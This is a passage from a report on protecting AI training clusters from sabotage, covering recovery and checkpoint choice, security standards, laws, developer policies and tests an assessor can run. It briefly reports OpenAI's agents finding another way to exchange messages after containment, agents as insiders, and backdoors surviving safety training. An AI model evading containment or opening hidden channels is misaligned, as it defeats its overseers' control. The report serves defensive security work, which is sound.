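Next, staff should disconnect the affected machines from the network but leave them switched on. For a faulty GPU, Zheng and colleagues remove the suspect group of machines, resume training within an hour, and look for the exact GPU later. This approach is sensible for a hardware fault but dangerous after an attack, because the attacker may still have access to the rest of the cluster. For example, OpenAI's agents found another way to exchange messages the day after the company resumed testing.

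The third step is to replace credentials, working from computers that have had no contact with the cluster. The operator starts with the administrators' accounts and the system that issues passwords and keys, because an attacker who controls those can obtain any new credential. The operator then replaces every key the affected machines could read, including signing keys, and a second person confirms that the old ones no longer work. LiteLLM's second compromise happened because nobody revoked a key that staff had already listed for revocation.

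The operator can then rebuild the cluster from trusted sources. It should start with the build system, since a compromised one would put the malicious code back into every new image. Staff reinstall firmware and operating systems, build the training image from reviewed source code and check the data against the approved hashes. Restoring the old image would be quicker but might bring back the attacker's code.

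### Choosing a checkpoint

The last step is to choose a checkpoint to resume from. Even the last checkpoint before the loss began to look strange may be compromised, because the tampering may have started much earlier. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a hardware fault that visibly affects one step in 10,000 would take about 10,000 steps to notice and would spoil at least ten checkpoints. On the invented cluster, 10,000 steps take nine days.

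The operator should look for the last checkpoint saved before the attacker could have changed anything. Its hash should match a record that another team stored at the time, and the logs should show that the run had used only approved code and data up to that point. Suppose the attacker first gained access on day 40 and the last checkpoint that meets these conditions is from day 39. Returning to it on day 52 loses 13 days of work, which cost about $10 million. If the investigation and rebuilding take another four days, the idle time adds $3.1 million.

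The operator may be able to save some of that work. If the tampering appears from the logs to have begun around day 46, a team could pick seven random hours from days 39 to 45 and rerun each in full on clean machines from its hourly checkpoint, about 320 steps in total. If 1% of the steps in those days were corrupt and scattered at random, the team would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, or less if the corrupt steps were bunched together. The check would cost about $224,000 and could save six days of training, worth $4.6 million. Relying on it is reasonable if the attacker seems to have wanted to make the model worse, but unwise if the attacker may have implanted a behaviour, because a few altered steps might be enough to do that and later training might not remove it. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which backdoors survived safety training.

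Anything the operator made from a suspect checkpoint needs the same treatment. Staff may have used the checkpoint to write training data, grade another model's answers or start a smaller model. If they restore only the main run, those products could reintroduce the attacker's changes.

When training resumes from day 39, the operator should compare the hashes of the new steps with the old records. If the rebuilt software does the arithmetic in exactly the same way, the hashes should match until the step where the tampering began. Investigators can then date the tampering precisely with almost no extra computation, because the cluster has to repeat those steps anyway. If the first step differs, the operator should pause again, because the tampering may have begun before day 39.

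## Judging whether a facility is protected

An operator can write all these measures into a policy without any of them working, so an assessor has to find out whether they work. The assessor may be a regulator, an insurer, a customer who rents the cluster, or an internal team that does not report to the people it checks. The first difficulty is choosing what to measure the facility against.

### What the standards cover

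In SP 800-239, a draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, drew on 21 experts and reached the same conclusion.

NIST published SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It is still an initial public draft. It describes threats from suppliers, insiders, firmware and silent data corruption, but covers only the computing environment. It leaves the supply chain, staff, buildings, power and cooling to a related project, so an operator could follow every recommendation and still buy servers from a supplier it had never checked. The draft also recommends human approval for critical actions, but its examples are about releasing a finished model, not changing a training run.

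The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published by the non-profit SL5 Task Force in March 2026, is an overlay, or set of additions, to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Its strictest rules apply to isolated networks called weight enclaves, which contain every machine that works directly with the most sensitive weights, including training machines. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Two people must approve critical operations, and for operations on weights, at least one must come from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the company tests a sample, for example to check that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

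Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard is stronger against theft than against sabotage. Its last line of defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It requires companies to screen outside data for poisoning, but states that the best available methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. It leaves measures specific to misaligned AI models to later versions.

SL3 is the level that suits the hypothetical cluster, and NIST (2026) lists a talk on a RAND standard for it at its July workshop. Assessors can already use RAND's published reports. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that SL3 introduces formal data classification, an insider-threat programme, divided networks and supply-chain checks, and that developers can probably start on these now. But that study, like RAND's 2024 report, is about theft, so a facility could meet the recommendations in both and still be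 easy to sabotage.

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework applies to software of any kind. Under a 2024 supplement for AI, developers should protect training data and weights from unauthorised changes and check the data before using it. NIST plans to base a set of controls for AI developers on this supplement. Organisations may adapt or omit items to suit their risks, according to slides from the Printer Working Group (2024), an industry standards body. If a company says it follows the framework, the assessor should ask which items it omitted and why.

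| Document | Supply chain | Insiders | Integrity of a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Tomlinson | Describes the threats but leaves requirements to another project | The same, although it counts AI agents as insiders | Monitoring, records of data and model versions, recovery from faults |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Supplier reviews, hardware tests and signed code | Five vetting levels and two-person approval | Signed code and screening of outside data |
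| RAND's SL3 measures | Software inventory; suppliers as secure as the company | Included among the attackers to stop | Outside the 2024 report's scope |
| NIST's software framework and AI supplement | Checks on outside components | Limits on who can change code | Protection of data and weights from unauthorised changes |

All four are voluntary. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that voluntary NIST publications have often later become contract requirements, and that SP 800-239 may too.

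### What an ordinary certificate leaves out

Many data centres already hold security certificates. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only for AI training. The standards included ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, a common audit for cloud companies. It found them effective for ordinary data centres, but none was designed for AI training.

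Conventional security focuses on traffic entering and leaving a building, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between accelerators, often with no point where it can be inspected. Monitoring tools may be unable to keep up with the volume, and staff are reluctant to stop a run to investigate because idle accelerators are expensive. The foundation also found too little protection for management systems, firmware and checkpoints, and too few defences against spies who pick up electromagnetic signals from equipment.

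The gap around checkpoints is the most likely to mislead an assessor. An auditor could confirm that a company reviews access to its customer database every quarter without asking who can replace a checkpoint. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where a training cluster needs something different. The assessor should ask for that document, because an operator that has never written one has probably not thought about the differences.

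The foundation also called for a shared vocabulary of AI security incidents, with a response plan for each. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA supplied part of this in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten voluntary practices include protecting monitoring tools and verifying containment before agents resume work, which might have helped OpenAI in July. However, the agencies count an event as an incident only if nobody directed the agent to act as it did. Their definition would therefore exclude a case in which a hostile engineer told an agent to corrupt the training code.

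### What the law requires

| Rule | When it applies | Who must comply | Main duties relevant to a training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
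| Illinois's SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Protect weights; commission an independent audit every year |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for new models | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most duties from 11 December 2027 | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Secure products, security updates and reports of exploited flaws |
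| US federal purchasing rules | Depends on the contract | Suppliers to government agencies | Whatever security practices the agency specifies |

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering an insider who tampers with a model. A large developer's framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside it. The developer must also follow its framework, so an assessor can check the company's practices against its published claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

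The reporting duty is much narrower. Under SB 53, tampering with weights is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer that lost $69 million to a sabotaged run would normally not have to report it. There is an exception if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 may also not cover small training runs, because it applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each accelerator in the invented cluster sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the 90-day run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. The law would then cover the developer only if it had also trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold.

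According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Illinois's law requires safeguards to protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Editing a stored checkpoint is plainly tampering with the weights, but if someone alters the training program so that the cluster calculates different weights, a developer might argue that nobody tampered with the weights themselves. A court could well reject that argument, but an auditor should ask about code, data and dependencies without waiting for a ruling.

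The EU AI Act's duty to provide "adequate" protection is broad enough to include sabotage of a training cluster, though "adequate" leaves much to judgement. The Cyber Resilience Act helps the operator mainly by regulating its suppliers. A company that sells servers or network equipment in the EU must now report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, it must also keep an SBOM and check the outside components it uses. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover a training program that a developer writes for itself and never sells.

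US federal rules on software suppliers have become looser. From 2022, the White House budget office required agencies to get a signed statement that their suppliers followed NIST's secure software practices. It withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and let each agency decide what evidence to demand. A developer that sells models to the government may therefore face much stricter terms from some agencies than from others, and those terms may not cover the cluster where it trained the model.

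### What developers promise

Developers' own policies are mostly about theft, so an assessor has to ask separately about sabotage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied in 2024 committed the developer to protecting model weights from theft by increasingly sophisticated attackers as models became more dangerous.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The company's May 2025 security standard was meant to stop criminals and many insiders. It did not cover attacks by states that targeted Anthropic specifically, or by employees who already had access to the systems that handle weights or could readily request it. Those employees are best placed to tamper with a checkpoint, so an assessor should establish whether the company now defends against them. Anthropic also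 publishes a policy for reporting breaches of its commitments and protecting staff who report them.

Google DeepMind's framework has used RAND's security levels. According to the commentary site AI Lab Watch, the framework recommended about SL2 to about SL4, depending on a model's abilities, with SL4 for AI that does nearly all AI research without people. SL2 would not protect against insiders, and even SL4 would not protect against the most capable states' top-priority operations. AI Lab Watch objected that these were only recommendations, with no details or way to hold the company to them.

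In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that reached the framework's most dangerous category until it had specified adequate security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised the company for not committing to any concrete measures or benchmarks for the category below. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. An assessor should ask early on which insiders OpenAI expects to stop, because neither Nevo's criticism nor OpenAI's support for regulation specifies this.

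The latest evidence about actual security is a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026, relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is too low to stop skilled state hackers reliably. The sources are anonymous, but the rating is consistent with the exclusions in Anthropic's 2025 standard. The rating covers protection against theft, so it shows little about whether either company would notice a sabotaged training run.

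### Evidence and tests

An operator's documents show what it intended, so an assessor also needs tests to see what its systems do. The table pairs documents with tests for the main claims an operator might make. The assessor should use spare servers and dummy files wherever possible, and agree in advance on who can stop a test.

| Claim | Evidence to request | Test to run | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
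| Outside software enters only through the mirror | Mirror logs and the SBOM for the running image | Ask a build machine to download a harmless package from a public registry | The download succeeds, or the image contains a package the mirror never supplied |
| The image comes from reviewed code | Build attestation and approvals | Rebuild the image elsewhere from the reviewed source | Nobody can explain a difference |
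| The cluster runs only approved software | The deployment policy, with all refusals and overrides | Submit an unapproved but harmless program | The program runs |
| No one person can change the run | A map of who can change each item and the access rules | Have a repository owner try to switch off the approval rule on a copy of the repository | One person succeeds |
| Nobody can swap a checkpoint unnoticed | Signed file lists with step numbers | Try to resume a test job from an altered checkpoint, then from an old one | Either loads without approval |
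| Servers run known firmware | Attestation reports and reference values | Present a spare server with outdated firmware | The server may join a run |
| Administrators can't edit the logs | The settings of the separate log system | Have an administrator try to delete a test entry | The entry disappears |
| Agents have narrow permissions | A list of agent identities, tasks and owners | Use an agent's identity to try to store a file on the mirror | The mirror accepts it |
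| Staff revoke leaked keys promptly | An inventory of keys and past revocation times | Report a dummy key as leaked | The key still works after the deadline |
| The checking team would notice sabotage | Records of repeated steps and investigations | Alter some steps of a small test run without telling the team | The team reports a clean run |
| The operator can rebuild safely | Notes from the last recovery exercise | Rebuild a few spare servers from trusted sources | Staff need a file or password from the suspect cluster |

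The assessor should choose the samples, because an operator who chooses them can avoid those that would reveal problems. As with repeated training steps, a random sample finds widespread failures but can easily miss a single one. If 5% of the main run's 1,800 changes (20 a day) had skipped review, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A script that compares every deployed change with its approval would find even a single case, so sampling is better kept for checks that need human judgement, such as whether reviewers understood what they approved.

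Nevo proposes much tougher tests for strategically important AI systems. US intelligence and military agencies would attack these systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot replicate. Some tests would start with an insider's credentials. This matters because a test that starts outside the building may not get past the outer defences, leaving the controls on employees untested.

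How far an assessment can be trusted also depends on who does it. The SL5 standard lets a company's own security chief accredit its buildings, but lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. A RAND study describes four alternatives: government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, government authorisation of developers that sell to federal agencies, certification by an industry group, and self-regulation with closer government help. Illinois's audits will be an early test of outside assessment if the auditors examine the cluster as well as the paperwork.

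### A harmless program that the cluster should refuse

The deployment test takes little effort, and its results are hard to dispute. The assessor writes a small program that prints a unique phrase and stops, without reading data or contacting other machines. A senior manager approves the test, but the staff on duty do not know when it will happen. The assessor then submits several versions through an ordinary engineer's account.

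| Version submitted | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Reviewed, built and approved normally | Runs |
| Never reviewed or signed | Refused |
| Built and signed by the genuine build service, but from an unapproved repository | Refused |
| Approved, then altered by one character | Refused |
| Approved in the past, but since withdrawn | Refused |
| Unapproved, submitted with the emergency override | Runs, and alerts the run's owners and the security team |

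The approved version is a control. If the cluster rejects it too, the other rejections may have an irrelevant cause, such as a mistake in the job's settings. The version from an unapproved repository is the most revealing, because a gate that checks only for a valid signature will let it through.

To pass a facility, the assessor should confirm that the gate refused the program and that the log on the separate system recorded the account, the program's hash and the reason for the refusal. The assessor should also check whether the alert reached a person and what that person did. If staff dismissed it as a routine error, they might do the same during an attack. If the gate is in monitoring mode, the assessor should record a failure, even if the gate's reports are accurate.

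One refusal does not prove that every server is protected. On a Slurm cluster where each server runs its own check, an administrator may have forgotten to install it on some of them. A random sample could miss those servers, but testing all 2,000 during a pause between jobs would find them. If that took a minute, the idle time would cost about $530.

Even a gate that passes every part of this test could approve unsafe software. It might have admitted the malicious TanStack packages, because their attestations were valid.

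### Whether to start on SL5 now

Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the US government own them. At $20 billion, they would cost as much as about 290 of the invented runs. No operator of that size could justify the expense to protect its own work, and Nevo's argument is based on the harm to everyone else. For example, if a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer. A developer would also fall behind its rivals if it were the only one to pay for much better security.

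The draft SL5 standard would also change how people work. It requires two authorised people to be present in the protected areas at all times and bans wireless devices there. Each weight enclave must fit in one building, and large transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical media. The Task Force admits that these enclave rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

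The argument for starting early is that some delays cannot be shortened by spending more. Chip makers have to include security features before they finish a design, so a buyer who asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation of chips. Secure buildings and vetting programmes also take years. The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that without a special effort, AI will probably automate much of AI research before any developer reaches that level.

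Operators have good reasons not to build everything now. The standard is a first draft (version 0.1), and its open questions include whether private companies can vet staff well enough and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. An operator that builds to this draft might have to rebuild for version 1.0.

Pilot facilities are a sensible compromise. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that companies could already use proven technology to build very secure centres that only run finished models. These centres depend on fixed software and limited connections. Training is harder to protect this way because engineers keep changing the code, but a pilot would let staff practise the procedures and find out what they cost. Nevo likewise suggests small pilots that run models without pre-training them.

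The operator of the hypothetical cluster can separate planning from construction. Suppose it would cost $5 million to put security features into the next chip contract, choose a suitable site and design a vetting programme, and that there is a 10% chance of needing SL5 before the end of the decade. The operator would then spend an average of $50 million for each time the preparation was needed, which is less than the price of one training run. It would have to decide early whether the building must resist sabotage as well as theft, because the draft standard's construction requirements depend partly on that choice.
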